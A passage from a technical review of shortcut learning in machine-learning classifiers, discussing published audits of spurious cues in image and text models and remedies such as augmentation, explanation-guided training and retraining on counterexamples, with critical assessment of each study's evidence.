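| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.917 | 0.925 |

Networks did considerably better when first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection in which some of the cues, such as bird feeders and flags, are classes of their own. They still did badly on some classes, such as flagpoles and bookshops. SpuFix helped the robust network most, since the components came from that network. It lowered that network's accuracy on ordinary test pictures by 0.6 points, but some of the lost answers had been right only because of a spurious feature. For example, some test pictures labelled "puck" show no visible puck.

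Neuhaus and colleagues included a picture only if at least two of four networks had misclassified it as the class in question, so the AUC values do not measure how often a network classifies a photograph of a feeder as a hummingbird. Part of the robust ResNet-50's low score comes from this selection, because it was one of the four networks.

### Models trained without labels

Instead of training a classifier from scratch, many developers now build a small one on the output (the representation) of a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data. A cue that dominates the representation can become a shortcut in every classifier built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such cues in models trained without class labels. The figures here are from the preprint. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*,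 according to BIFOLD, the authors' institute in Berlin.

Without labels there is no class score to explain, so they explained why a model represents two images as similar. The similarity is the dot product of the two representations, s = Σ_k Φ_k(x) Φ_k(x′). They ran layer-wise relevance propagation for every entry k on both images and combined the results:

R_ij = Σ_k R_i(Φ_k(x)) · R_j(Φ_k(x′)).

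A high R_ij means that part i of the first image and part j of the second together make the images similar.

PubMedCLIP, a model trained to match medical images with their captions, rated pairs of COVID-19 X-rays as similar largely because both images contained text annotations. A classifier built on the model reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, but it raised false alarms on 40% of the negative images from the source that also supplied the positive images. There were only 25 such negative images, so the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 21% to 61%. The false alarms are consistent with a reliance on text, but other differences between the image sources could also have caused them.

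The evidence on ordinary photographs is stronger. CLIP, the general model that PubMedCLIP is based on, represented two garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner. When Kauffmann and colleagues inserted the logo into every test picture, the accuracy of a CLIP-based classifier for eight kinds of truck fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two other models trained without labels, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, had relied on the truck itself and lost at most 0.3 points. After Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, accuracy with the logo rose to 85.0%.

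In all three models, the similarity between pictures of fish came from the people in the background. Kauffmann and colleagues kept only the pictures with people and balanced the classes, so that the presence of a person no longer helped identify the fish. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points for SimCLR and by 7.5 for Barlow Twins. But it also fell by 2.0 points for a network trained with labels, so these pictures may simply be harder.

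They attribute these cues to the training tasks more than to the data. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and text in a picture helps with that. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise when two crops come from the same picture, and a person in the middle is easy to recognise in both. If this is right, an auditor could use a model's training task to guess which cues it relies on before looking at any explanation.

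#### A cue without an outline

The last case is a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which compares a photograph of a product with photographs of flawless ones and raises an alarm if the distance is large. Its heatmaps mostly marked the defects but also put some relevance on the background. To find out why, Kauffmann and colleagues added a step that converts the picture into spatial frequencies and back. This step doesn't change the prediction, but it let them assign relevance to frequencies as well as pixels. The background relevance came mainly from high frequencies, which correspond to fine detail.

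Such detail depends on how software shrinks a photograph. When Kauffmann and colleagues switched to a resizing method that smooths the image, the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%, and the F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Blurring the input raised the F1 score to 0.93. This was one of the few audits to find a cue that covers the whole image, which a segment attribution table could not have isolated. They tested only five of the dataset's 15 product types, chosen because the detector did well on them.

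### Removing one patch at a time

A vision transformer divides a picture into square patches, called tokens, and can process a picture with some of them missing. An auditor can therefore remove part of the input without painting a black rectangle over it. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, published in April 2026, base an audit on this. They remove each of the 196 tokens in turn and record how far the probability of the correct class falls, Δ_k = ŷ − ŷ₋ₖ. Then they compare the tokens inside and outside the box that ImageNet's annotators drew around the object:

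M-TSI = (largest Δ_k outside the box) / (largest Δ_k inside the box).

A second index uses averages instead of maxima. Values above 1 mean that the surroundings matter more than the object.

Kang and colleagues compared three networks with the same architecture on 26,317 validation pictures that all three classified correctly. The mean M-TSI was 0.64 for a network trained with labels, 0.68 for one first trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures (MAE), and 0.35 for one first trained to produce consistent representations of unlabelled pictures (DINO). Training without class labels therefore does not always increase reliance on the surroundings.

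Space bar, puck and ping-pong ball were the three classes with the highest values in all three networks. These objects are tiny, and small boxes raise the index. If a box covers ten of the 196 tokens and the influences are pure noise, the largest influence will fall outside the box with probability 186/196, or 95%. Kang and colleagues looked at several hundred high-scoring pictures and found various causes. Some pictures showed watermarks or people in sports clothing, but in others the box was wrong, or the class was almost the same as another, as with "space bar" and "typewriter keyboard". The index is useful for choosing pictures to inspect, but not for counting shortcuts.

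Removing single tokens can also miss a watermark that covers several of them, if the network needs only one to recognise it.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the index on known shortcuts. They compared it with a second test, which adds noise inside or outside the object, on 4,375 pictures from 20 classes. Depending on the network and index, the two tests gave the same answer about whether the surroundings mattered more than the object in 59.5% to 79.5% of cases. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often the tests would agree by chance. If each test flagged a fifth of the pictures at random, they would agree on 68% (0.2² + 0.8²).

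Kang and colleagues also applied the method to networks that classify masses on mammograms. In some images, the influential tokens were outside the breast area, for example on fatty chest tissue. These examples are a reason to investigate, but the paper does not report how common such images were, and the researchers did not edit the tissue or test the networks at another hospital.

### Influential words in text

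A text classifier can learn that film reviews mentioning Spielberg are usually positive. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, search for such words in three steps:

1. Extract influential words. For each word, they average the attention it receives in BERT, a widely used language model, weighted by the probability of the predicted label. A word that occurs c times receives a penalty of λ / log(1 + c), because rare words can score highly by accident.
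2. Compare datasets. They apply the same classifier to reviews of another kind, rescale the scores in each dataset to run from 0 to 1, and subtract. "Good" matters in both datasets and drops out, while "Spielberg" matters only for films and stays.
3. Replace each remaining word with synonyms. "Delicious" also matters in only one kind of review, but it is a legitimate sign of a good restaurant. Wang and colleagues assume that accuracy will change little when a synonym replaces a legitimate word and more when it replaces a shortcut cue.

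Three paid annotators per word judged whether it determined the sentiment of sample sentences. The table gives the share of the top 50 words that they considered spurious:

| Reviews | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (SST-2) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

Each step helped on the film and Yelp reviews. For the kitchen reviews, the list was mostly product names such as "Pyrex" and "Cuisinart". But the annotators judged only whether a word ought to matter. The evidence that the classifier relies on a word comes from the attention scores and the synonym test, and neither is conclusive. In one example, replacing "bread" with "loaf" flipped the prediction, but it also produced the odd phrase "keep loaf I made fresh".

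When Wang and colleagues masked the words that annotators had confirmed as shortcuts and retrained the classifiers, the benefits were small. A classifier trained on kitchen reviews improved from 71.5% to 72.8% on film reviews, and one trained on film reviews improved from 87.4% to 87.7% on kitchen reviews. Either these words had done little harm or the retrained classifiers relied on other shortcuts instead.

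They also tested the method on biographies of surgeons and physicians, in which earlier researchers had strengthened the link between gender and profession. The method's top 50 words included nine of the 12 gendered words on a prepared list. Retraining without the identified words narrowed the accuracy gap between men and women from 5.5 to 0.9 points, but mainly because accuracy for women fell from 99.5% to 92.4%.

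#### Words that matter everywhere

The second step of Wang and colleagues' method assumes that a word that influences predictions in several datasets is legitimate. In *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023) follow Joshi and colleagues (2022) in objecting that such a word may be relevant to the label without being sufficient to determine it. A classifier that predicts "positive" whenever it sees "good" will misclassify "This movie is not good". This rule is a shortcut, but Wang and colleagues' method would discard "good" as a possible shortcut because the word matters in every kind of review.

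Haraguchi and colleagues make no assumption about which words are legitimate. They mask the least important words of a text one by one until the prediction flips. The words that remained just before the flip, together with the predicted label, form a pattern such as "worst" → negative. A pattern counts as a shortcut if it meets three conditions:

- On outside data, the model predicts the label for more than half of the texts that contain the words.
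- On data like the training data, more than 70% of such predictions are correct.
- On outside data, the model does worse on texts that contain the words than on the whole dataset.

One tested model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The word "not" in the second sentence led it to predict a contradiction. On in-distribution data, 94.5% of these predictions were right, but on out-of-distribution data the model's F1 score was 55.6 points lower for texts with this pattern than overall. For a sentiment classifier that linked "worst" to a negative label, the corresponding gap was 25.4 points. Many of the out-of-distribution reviews labeled neutral contained both praise and criticism, and the classifier apparently relied on only one of the two.

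These results support the objection, but a drop in accuracy on texts that contain a word does not prove that the word caused it, because such texts may be harder for other reasons. The method also needs labelled outside data, which Haraguchi and colleagues say are difficult to obtain for some tasks and languages. Wang and colleagues' method needs only unlabelled text of another kind for its comparison, so it remains useful for finding names and products.

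### The missing count of failures

These cases show that audits sometimes find shortcuts, but not how often. Nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in ImageNet or in a COVID-19 classifier, so the share an audit found is unknown. Researchers are also probably less likely to publish an audit that found nothing, and such a result could mean either that the model doesn't rely on shortcuts or that the audit missed one.

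Comparing two audits of the same dataset can reveal some of what one of them missed. Before Neuhaus and colleagues, Singla and Feizi had searched ImageNet by inspecting the five most important neurons for each class. They reported 630 spurious features in 357 classes. This was almost twice as many features as Neuhaus and colleagues reported, partly because Singla and Feizi used looser criteria, but their list lacked the bird feeder, the graffiti and the eucalyptus that Neuhaus and colleagues found.

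In principle, one can estimate the total number of shortcuts from the overlap between two audits, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. If one audit finds 60 shortcuts, a second finds 50, and 30 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The two audits found 80 different shortcuts between them, so about 20 remain undiscovered. But the calculation assumes that the audits are independent and that every shortcut is equally easy to find. Two audits that both rely on heatmaps will tend to find the same conspicuous objects and miss the same colour casts, so the true total would be higher than the estimate.

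Many of the confirmations also relied on data that an auditor without an out-of-distribution test set would not have. DeGrave and colleagues had X-rays from other hospitals, Haraguchi and colleagues had labelled outside texts, and Neuhaus and colleagues had photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, which are an out-of-distribution test set. Only a few tests, such as cutting out the horse tag, swapping the side markers and inserting the truck logo, needed no data beyond edited copies of existing images.

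However, Neuhaus and colleagues did not have their test set when they began. They used the components to decide what to look for, then found it in a collection of nine million photographs. Searching for a few dozen pictures to test a specific suspicion is far easier than collecting data that might break any correlation. This works for everyday objects because photographs of them are plentiful, but a hospital that suspects a scanner artefact has no comparable collection to search.

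## Augmentation and explanation-guided training

After finding a shortcut, a developer may try to remove it without collecting new data. One way is data augmentation, which trains the model on altered copies of the images with their original labels. Another is explanation-guided training, which uses an outline of the relevant part of each image to steer the model towards that part. Hinns and Martens combined augmentation with added examples when they retrained their action-recognition model, so other experiments are needed to show what augmentation does by itself.

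### Breaking the link between cue and label

An augmentation weakens a shortcut only if it weakens the link between the cue and the label. Suppose that classes A and B are the same size, that a corner tag appears on 98% of B and 2% of A, and that random cropping removes it from half of the training copies. The tag then appears on 49% of B and 1% of A, so a tagged picture still belongs to B in 98% of cases (49 / 50). An untagged picture, however, now belongs to A in only 66% of cases (99 / 150), down from 98% before cropping. The model has to learn other features to classify the untagged pictures, but training still does not discourage it from using the tag when it is present.

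Flipping moves the tag to the other side and changes none of these figures. If every picture of class B has a grassy background, every mirror image and nearly every crop will still show grass. Random colour changes can hide a yellow cast, but they also alter the colour of the object, which may be a core feature. To make the tag useless, the developer would have to add or remove it at random so that it appears equally often in both classes, which she can do only if she knows about it.

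### Two shortcuts at once

Images often contain several cues, and removing one may not help with the others. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* with UrbanCars, a dataset they made by pasting a car and a second object onto a background. The network has to classify the car as urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a truck. Urban cars usually appear in settings such as alleys, next to objects such as fire hydrants, while country cars usually appear in settings such as forest roads, next to animals such as cows. In the training set, the background and the object each match the car in 95% of images, independently of each other. Only 20 of the 8,000 training images (0.25%) have both a mismatched background and a mismatched object.

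The table shows accuracy on the usual mix of images and how much it changes, in percentage points, when one or both cues are unusual.

| Training | Usual mix | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Mixup (blends two images and their labels) | 98.3% | −12.6 | −9.3 | −61.8 |
| CutMix (pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels) | 96.6% | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
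| Cutout (blanks out a rectangle) | 97.8% | −15.8 | −10.4 | −71.4 |
| AugMix (blends several altered copies of one image) | 98.2% | −10.3 | −12.1 | −70.2 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

None of the four general-purpose augmentations solved the problem. CutMix reduced the accuracy loss for unusual objects but tripled it for unusual backgrounds. A pasted rectangle may contain mostly background and still carry the label of its source image, which could teach the network to classify by background. The small increases for Cutout and AugMix mean little, because each cue is the only unusual one in about 250 test images, so half a percentage point is about one image.

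Methods that use group labels had the same problem when the labels covered only one cue. With background labels, GroupDRO, which gives more weight to groups where the model performs badly, reduced the loss for unusual backgrounds from 14.6 to 4.2 points but increased the loss for unusual objects from 11.3 to 26.9 points. EIIL's result depended on how long its first model had trained before it was used to infer the groups. After one pass through the data, the model's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of images and the object in 60.6%, and the groups inferred then mainly helped with the background. After two passes, both figures were about 71%, and the new groups helped with the object but increased the loss for unusual backgrounds to 21.5 points.

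Li and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate output layer for each type of augmentation and combines the layers according to the kind of change it detects in an image. It did well on both cues, but the developer must name the cues and supply an augmentation for each. Li and colleagues also used worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels to choose when to stop training all methods on UrbanCars.

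Li and colleagues found a natural example in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark with the name of a carton factory or a contact person. None of the validation pictures of cartons has it, so the ordinary test does not reveal its effect. When they put a similar watermark on every validation picture, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

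They then retrained only the last layer with different augmentations. Adding watermarks at random reduced the overall loss from 25.4 to 5.8 points, while altering textures or backgrounds hardly changed it. With those last two augmentations, the gain on cartons rose from 30 to 36 points, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the network relied more on the watermark. But ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the six-point increase amounts to three pictures. UrbanCars provides much stronger evidence that fixing one shortcut worsens another.

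### Why one group gets worse

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a simple linear model. Each feature adds a weight to the score of the class it points to. If the feature agrees with the label in a share ρ of the training examples, and the features are otherwise independent, its weight is

s = ln(ρ / (1 − ρ)).

Training on edits that randomise a cue reduces its weight to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. Alavi calls such a cue covered.

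Suppose the shape of the car agrees with the label in 90% of images (a weight of 2.20) and the background and object each agree in 95% (2.94 each). The margin of a group is the sum of the weights that point to the right class minus those that point to the wrong one, and the model is correct if the margin is positive. These are the margins when the shape points to the right class:

| Group | No cue covered | Background covered | Both covered |
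|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues usual | 8.09 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Only the background unusual | 2.20 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Only the object unusual | 2.20 | −0.75 | 2.20 |
| Both cues unusual | −3.69 | −0.75 | 2.20 |

Covering the background makes the model fail when only the object is unusual, because the background no longer compensates for the misleading object. The model does not rely on the object more than before, since the object's weight is still 2.94. Lower accuracy in a group is therefore not enough to show that reliance on the other cue has increased, although the name "Whac-A-Mole" suggests that it has. In general, if a cue with weight s points to the right class in a group, covering it makes the model fail on that group when the group's margin M before covering satisfied 0 < M ≤ s.

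The lowest margin of any group is the core feature's weight minus the weights of all uncovered cues. Covering more cues can only raise this margin, so worst-group accuracy cannot fall in this model. The margin can also be positive without the developer covering every cue. If the object agreed with the label in only 80% of images, its weight would be 1.39, and covering the background alone would leave a lowest margin of 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81.

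Neural networks mostly followed the model's predictions. Alavi trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in pictures with four planted cues: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each cue agreed with the label in 95% of images. Ordinary training gave 99.2% accuracy on similar images but 0% in the worst group. Covering all four cues raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%. Covering a cue that pointed to the right class lowered accuracy by 32.7 points on average when another, uncovered cue pointed to the wrong class.

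The effect was smaller for a pretrained network on bird photographs with two cues, a background and a watermark. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Covering both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

#### A weakness of some intervention tests

In another experiment, Alavi planted eight cues in the cat and dog pictures. Covering four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading, so training the network to ignore some cues did not make it ignore the rest.

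In this experiment, an intervention test that counted changed predictions found no shortcut in three of five runs, because the seven unedited cues outweighed the edited one. Measuring the change in the model's score revealed all eight. Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score also counts changed predictions, so it could miss a shortcut when other cues point to the same class. An auditor who can read the model's scores should also record how much they change.

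However, the change in the score needs a suitable baseline. When the baseline was small pixel changes, Alavi's test also flagged 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. Comparing each edit with a placebo of the same kind removed these false alarms.

### Edits made by generators

Alavi could edit the pictures because software had assembled them from separate layers. Editing real photographs usually requires an image generator, which may fail to change the cue or change the object as well. The table shows worst-group accuracy on three benchmarks. Ordinary training, which already included mild random cropping and horizontal flipping, reached only 20% on UrbanCars.

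| Dataset | Ordinary training | Exact edits | Generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% |
| CelebA (hair colour, with gender as the cue) | 44.8% | Not available | 42.8% |

In these experiments, software proposed the cues by comparing captions of held-out pictures that were hard for the model with captions of training pictures it classified confidently. It proposed the right cues on all three datasets. For the exact edits, the software only had to choose from a list of each benchmark's own operations. When a generator made the edits, it rarely damaged the object, but only 14–43% of the accepted edits changed the background to the other type. On CelebA, an automatic check rejected the gender edit in one run, and the other two runs kept no edits.

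An edit that changes the core feature but keeps the old label does more harm than one that changes nothing. If a generator turns a truck into a sedan and the label still says "country car", the network can fit that picture only by using something other than the car. In the linear model, the worst group stays correct as long as the share of such edits is below

δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1),

where p is how often the core feature agrees with the label, R is the total weight of the uncovered cues and σ(R) = 1 / (1 + e^(−R)). With p = 0.9 and every cue covered, up to half the edits may be wrong. If a cue that agrees with the label in 80% of images remains uncovered, the limit falls to 12.5%. On the bird photographs, 5% wrong edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4% when only the background was covered. Someone therefore has to check the edits, as in counterfactual knowledge distillation,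 where a person or a second model judges the generated images.

#### Chest X-rays in another view

A generator is most useful for a cue that can't be cut out by hand. Doctors take frontal chest X-rays from the back (PA) if the patient can stand, and often from the front (AP) if the patient is lying down. Patients with a large pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, tend to be less mobile, so a model can use the view as a shortcut for the diagnosis. The view affects the whole image, so cropping can't remove it.

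In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (September 2026), Xing, Rasal and colleagues presented a generator that shows how a patient's X-ray would have looked in the other view. They trained ten classifiers for effusion on data with increasingly strong correlations between view and diagnosis. The stronger the correlation, the more often a classifier changed its prediction when they changed the view. The classifiers' AUCs on real images all stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 and did not reveal this reliance on view.

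They then added copies of the training images in the other view, with the diagnosis unchanged. Under the strongest correlation, changing the view altered 11.5% of predictions from the classifier trained with these copies, compared with 59.3% without them. The 11.5% rate is close to the 11% they found for a classifier trained on data without the correlation. Duplicating the rare combinations of view and diagnosis did not keep the rate low at every correlation strength, and neither did ordinary augmentation (cropping, rotation, colour changes and erased patches).

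The test may overstate how well the remedy works, because the same generator produced both the added training images and the edits used to measure success. A classifier could learn to ignore this generator's changes and still respond to real differences between the views. Measuring accuracy on real X-rays for each combination of view and diagnosis would show whether this happened.

The generator may also alter signs of the disease. When Xing and colleagues changed the view, a separate classifier still recognised the original effusion status in 73% of images, compared with 81% when they changed the patient's sex and 83% when they changed the age. Some of the relabelled copies may have had the wrong diagnosis. The method also requires someone to suspect that the model relies on the view and to record the view for every training image, so it can remove a shortcut that an audit has found but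 cannot replace the audit.

### Shortcuts in spatial frequencies

Some cues, such as spatial frequencies, are hard to name. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies, from broad areas of light and dark to fine texture, and a network may recognise a class from a few of them. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues looked for such frequency shortcuts in ten ImageNet classes in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023). They removed one frequency at a time from the pictures of a class and recorded how much the network's loss rose. They then kept only the 5% of frequencies whose removal had raised the loss most.

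If the network still recognises the class from these frequencies alone, they are sufficient for recognising it. If the network also assigns pictures of other classes to this class when they contain only those frequencies, it is probably using the frequencies as a shortcut. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of the class that the network still recognised, and the second is the share of other pictures that it wrongly assigned to the class.

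| Training | Siamese cat | Zebra | Container ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added augmentation | 80% / 4% | 80% / 12% | 54% / 19% |
| AutoAugment (combinations of geometric and colour changes) | 22% / 1% | 26% / 1% | 18% / 6% |
| AugMix | 34% / 3% | 16% / 1% | 88% / 24% |
| Stylised images (other textures, same shapes) | 98% / 55% | 6% / 0% | 6% / 6% |

Augmentation changed which shortcuts the network used. AugMix weakened the zebra shortcut and strengthened the container ship shortcut. Training on stylised images removed both but created a strong shortcut for Siamese cats, apparently based on shape. AutoAugment seems to have reduced all three, but average accuracy on ordinary test images also fell, from 92% to 86%.

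A later study, *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025), makes AutoAugment's success less certain. Wang and colleagues point out that removing one frequency at a time can miss frequencies that matter only in combination. They instead searched for whole sets of frequencies, starting with large blocks of the spectrum and refining the best ones. In a network trained without added augmentation, their search found sets for six of the ten classes that were each enough to recognise at least 60% of the class's pictures, while the older method had found such sets for only two. They did not test the network trained with AutoAugment, but the older method may have missed similar sets there too.

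The faster search also made it possible to examine all 1,000 ImageNet classes. With about 5% of the frequencies, a ResNet-50 could recognise more than 10% of the pictures in 421 classes, more than half in 33 and more than 90% in one. When the test pictures kept their textures, even if noisy or blurred, networks did better on classes with such shortcuts than on the others. They did worse on these classes when tested on a collection of paintings, cartoons and toys. An OOD test set that preserves textures can therefore make a model that depends on them look robust.

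Some of these may not be shortcuts. For a ResNet-18, the strongest one was for the class "window screen", which the network recognised in 66% of complete pictures and 94% of filtered ones. A fine mesh is arguably what makes something a window screen. Stripes are also a legitimate sign of a zebra, but the 2023 network classified a person in striped clothes as one. Frequency analysis alone is not enough to determine whether such features are shortcuts.

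### Training a model on its explanations

In explanation-guided training, the developer marks what the model should use, and the training method discourages the model from using anything else, so she does not need to know the cue. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) examines whether this training changes a model's behaviour or only its explanations.

They pasted pictures of clothes from ten classes onto small photographs and added one of three cues: a coloured square in the upper left corner, a type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. The cue matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. One test set had the same correlation as the training data. In the other, the cue matched the class in 10% of images, as it would by chance. They used a ResNet-18 and a pretrained vision transformer, and had an exact mask E of the object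 in every image.

Training minimised L = L_class + λ L_extra, where L_class is the ordinary classification loss and λ sets the strength of the guidance. They compared four versions of L_extra:

| Objective | What it encourages | L_extra |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Classifying the object correctly on a plain background | CrossEntropy(f(object only), y) |
| Uncertainty | Favouring no class when a disc covers the object | KL(f(object covered) ‖ uniform) |
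| Invariance | No attribution outside the object | ‖ξ ⊙ (1 − E)‖₁ |
| Alignment | An attribution map with the shape of the object | 1 − cos(ξ, E) |

Here f gives the predicted class probabilities, y is the correct class, ξ is the normalised map of gradients for that class, and ⊙ multiplies two maps pixel by pixel. Sufficiency and uncertainty use the mask to make new training images, so Dembinsky and colleagues call them rationale-based augmentation. Invariance and alignment act on the map without changing the images.

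#### Accuracy and reliance

On the test set with random cues, rationale-based augmentation raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. Sufficiency produced the clearest gains, mainly for the coloured square and strongly correlated backgrounds. Uncertainty rarely helped. Constraining the maps raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average.

Dembinsky and colleagues also tested the networks on images with only the object and images with only the cue. They subtracted the second accuracy from the first:

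Φ = A_object − A_cue.

Without guidance, the ResNet relied more on the coloured square than on the clothes, even when the square matched the class in only half of the training images. The sufficiency objective shifted its reliance towards the clothes more consistently than any other single objective. Sufficiency is also the study's most useful test for an auditor, because it needs only masks and edited copies of existing images. However, the unfamiliar plain background may itself affect the predictions.

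#### Plausible maps

The attribution maps improved most under the objectives that did less for accuracy. Dembinsky and colleagues measured plausibility as the share of absolute attribution that falls on the object:

IM = Σ_{i in object} |ξ_i| / Σ_i |ξ_i|.

Invariance and alignment raised this share by up to 14 percentage points on average, and sufficiency raised it by less. The gains were largest for gradient-based explanations, which resemble the maps used in training. They were smaller and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which hide parts of the image.

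A gradient can be zero at the actual input even though removing the cue would change the output. The invariance objective then imposes no penalty, so the map can look right while the network still uses the cue. Dembinsky and colleagues did not show that their networks behaved this way, but they similarly conclude from their results that agreement with the mask is a proxy for the desired behaviour, and that training can improve the proxy without improving the behaviour.

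They also measured fidelity, which is how well a map identifies the pixels that affect the prediction. Their score compares replacing the most important pixels first with replacing the least important first:

DDS = Σ_i (L_i − M_i) ((n − i + 1) / n)³,

where n is the number of steps. L_i is 1 if the prediction is still the same after i steps that begin with the least important pixels, and M_i is the same measure for steps that begin with the most important. A good map makes M_i fall to zero early while L_i stays at 1.

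Changes in fidelity did not match changes in the model's behaviour either. When the background matched the class in 95% of training images, the sufficiency objective made the ResNet more accurate and more reliant on the clothes, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods. With the coloured square, a combination of all four objectives made the ResNet more accurate and its maps more plausible but less faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues think the training increased the maps' focus on the object more than it increased the network's reliance on it. Before the training, a map that marked the square could be entirely faithful, because the network was using the square.

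#### Choosing the strength of the guidance

The reported gains are probably larger than a developer could expect. Dembinsky and colleagues tried five values of λ and chose the one with the highest accuracy on the test set with random cues, which they also used to report the gains (an appendix mentions the validation set instead). Picking the best of five results on the same data tends to overstate the improvement, which matters most for a gain as small as 1.6 points.

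An auditor without an OOD test set could not make this choice. The shortcut still works on ordinary validation data, and several settings that helped on random cues reduced accuracy on that data. Choosing λ by ordinary accuracy could therefore favour a model that keeps the shortcut. The auditor could choose by Φ instead if she has masks and already knows the cue.

### What remains after retraining

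If a retrained model's maps now highlight the object, it may still be using the shortcut, especially if the training acted on the maps. The auditor should repeat the intervention test on the retrained model and test other suspected cues, since removing one cue may have exposed another. She can also check the model with an explanation method unlike the one used in training. The maps can also understate an improvement, since sufficiency changed behaviour more than it changed the maps.

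| Remedy | What the developer must supply | Cues likely to remain in use |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping and flipping | Nothing | Class-wide backgrounds; tags that survive the crop |
| General-purpose augmentation, such as AugMix | Nothing | Second shortcuts; some textures and shapes |
| Edits that randomise a cue | The cue and a reliable way to edit it | Every cue that the edits do not cover |
| Training on the object alone | A mask of the object in every image | Colour casts; cues that overlap the object |
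| Constraining the attribution map | A mask of the object in every image | Possibly any cue, including a separate patch |

Training on the object alone does not remove a colour cast, because the mask keeps the object's pixels and their tint. If the tint matches the class in 95% of the original images, it also matches in 95% of the added ones, which therefore reinforce the same shortcut. This explains why sufficiency helped less with colour than with the square. Randomising the tint would break its link to the class, but a developer would first have to suspect the tint, and randomising it would also remove useful information if colour helps to define the class.

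The same reasoning applies to any cue that overlaps the object, such as a lamp's reflection in a dog's eyes, although Dembinsky and colleagues tested only the colour cast. In a chest X-ray, masking out everything but the lungs would remove a hospital tag in the corner but not the traces the scanner leaves in the image of the lungs.

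## Adding a few counterexamples or test-like examples

The remedies in the previous section use images the developer already has. If she can collect a few dozen more, she can train on them, use them to choose between candidate models, or set them aside to audit the finished model. Forty images may be plenty for an audit but far too few for training.

### The arithmetic of training on them

Suppose class B has 490 training images with a watermark and 10 without, while class A has 10 with and 490 without. The watermark then agrees with the label in 98% of images. If the developer adds 40 counterexamples to each class, it still agrees in 490 of 540, or about 91%. In Alavi's linear model, this lowers the watermark's weight from 3.89 to 2.28, which is still slightly more than the 2.20 for a core feature that agrees with the label in 90% of images.

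Both classes need the extra images, because adding unmarked pictures of class B alone would leave the watermark as reliable a sign of B as before. Test-like examples reduce the agreement between watermark and class less than counterexamples do. If the watermark is unrelated to the class in actual use, about half of 40 test-like images will follow the cue by chance, and the agreement will fall only to 510 of 540 images, or 94%.

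Breaking the correlation completely would take 480 new counterexamples per class. The developer could instead give each of the 50 counterexamples 9.8 times the weight of an ordinary image. The watermark would then no longer predict the class in the weighted data, but a large network can memorise the 50 images and keep using the watermark for all the others.

### Correcting a model with eight images per group

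Delzer and Bender tried to correct their networks with five methods. Except in Follicles, each minority group had only eight training images.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) assumes that the network already computes the core feature but that its last layer gives the cue too much weight. It therefore retrains only that layer, using the same number of images from each group (here, 32 images in total). Group DRO retrains all layers on the whole training set and gives more weight to groups with a high loss.

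Two methods from the ClArC family (short for class artifact compensation) start from a concept vector v that represents the cue in an inner layer. P-ClArC inserts a step that replaces the activations a of every image with

a′ = a − v(v · a) + v(v · z),

where v has length 1 and z is the mean activation of images without the cue. All images then have the same component along v, so the later layers cannot use it to tell them apart. RR-ClArC instead retrains the network with an extra penalty, λ(∇f(a) · v)², on its sensitivity to the cue.

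Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) needs no group labels. A generator alters each image until the network's prediction flips, and a teacher judges whether the image's true class has changed. If only the watermark has changed, CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. Most such images are counterexamples, so CFKD produces the kind of data the other methods are short of.

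The table shows average group accuracy on the test images. All methods except CFKD received the true group labels.

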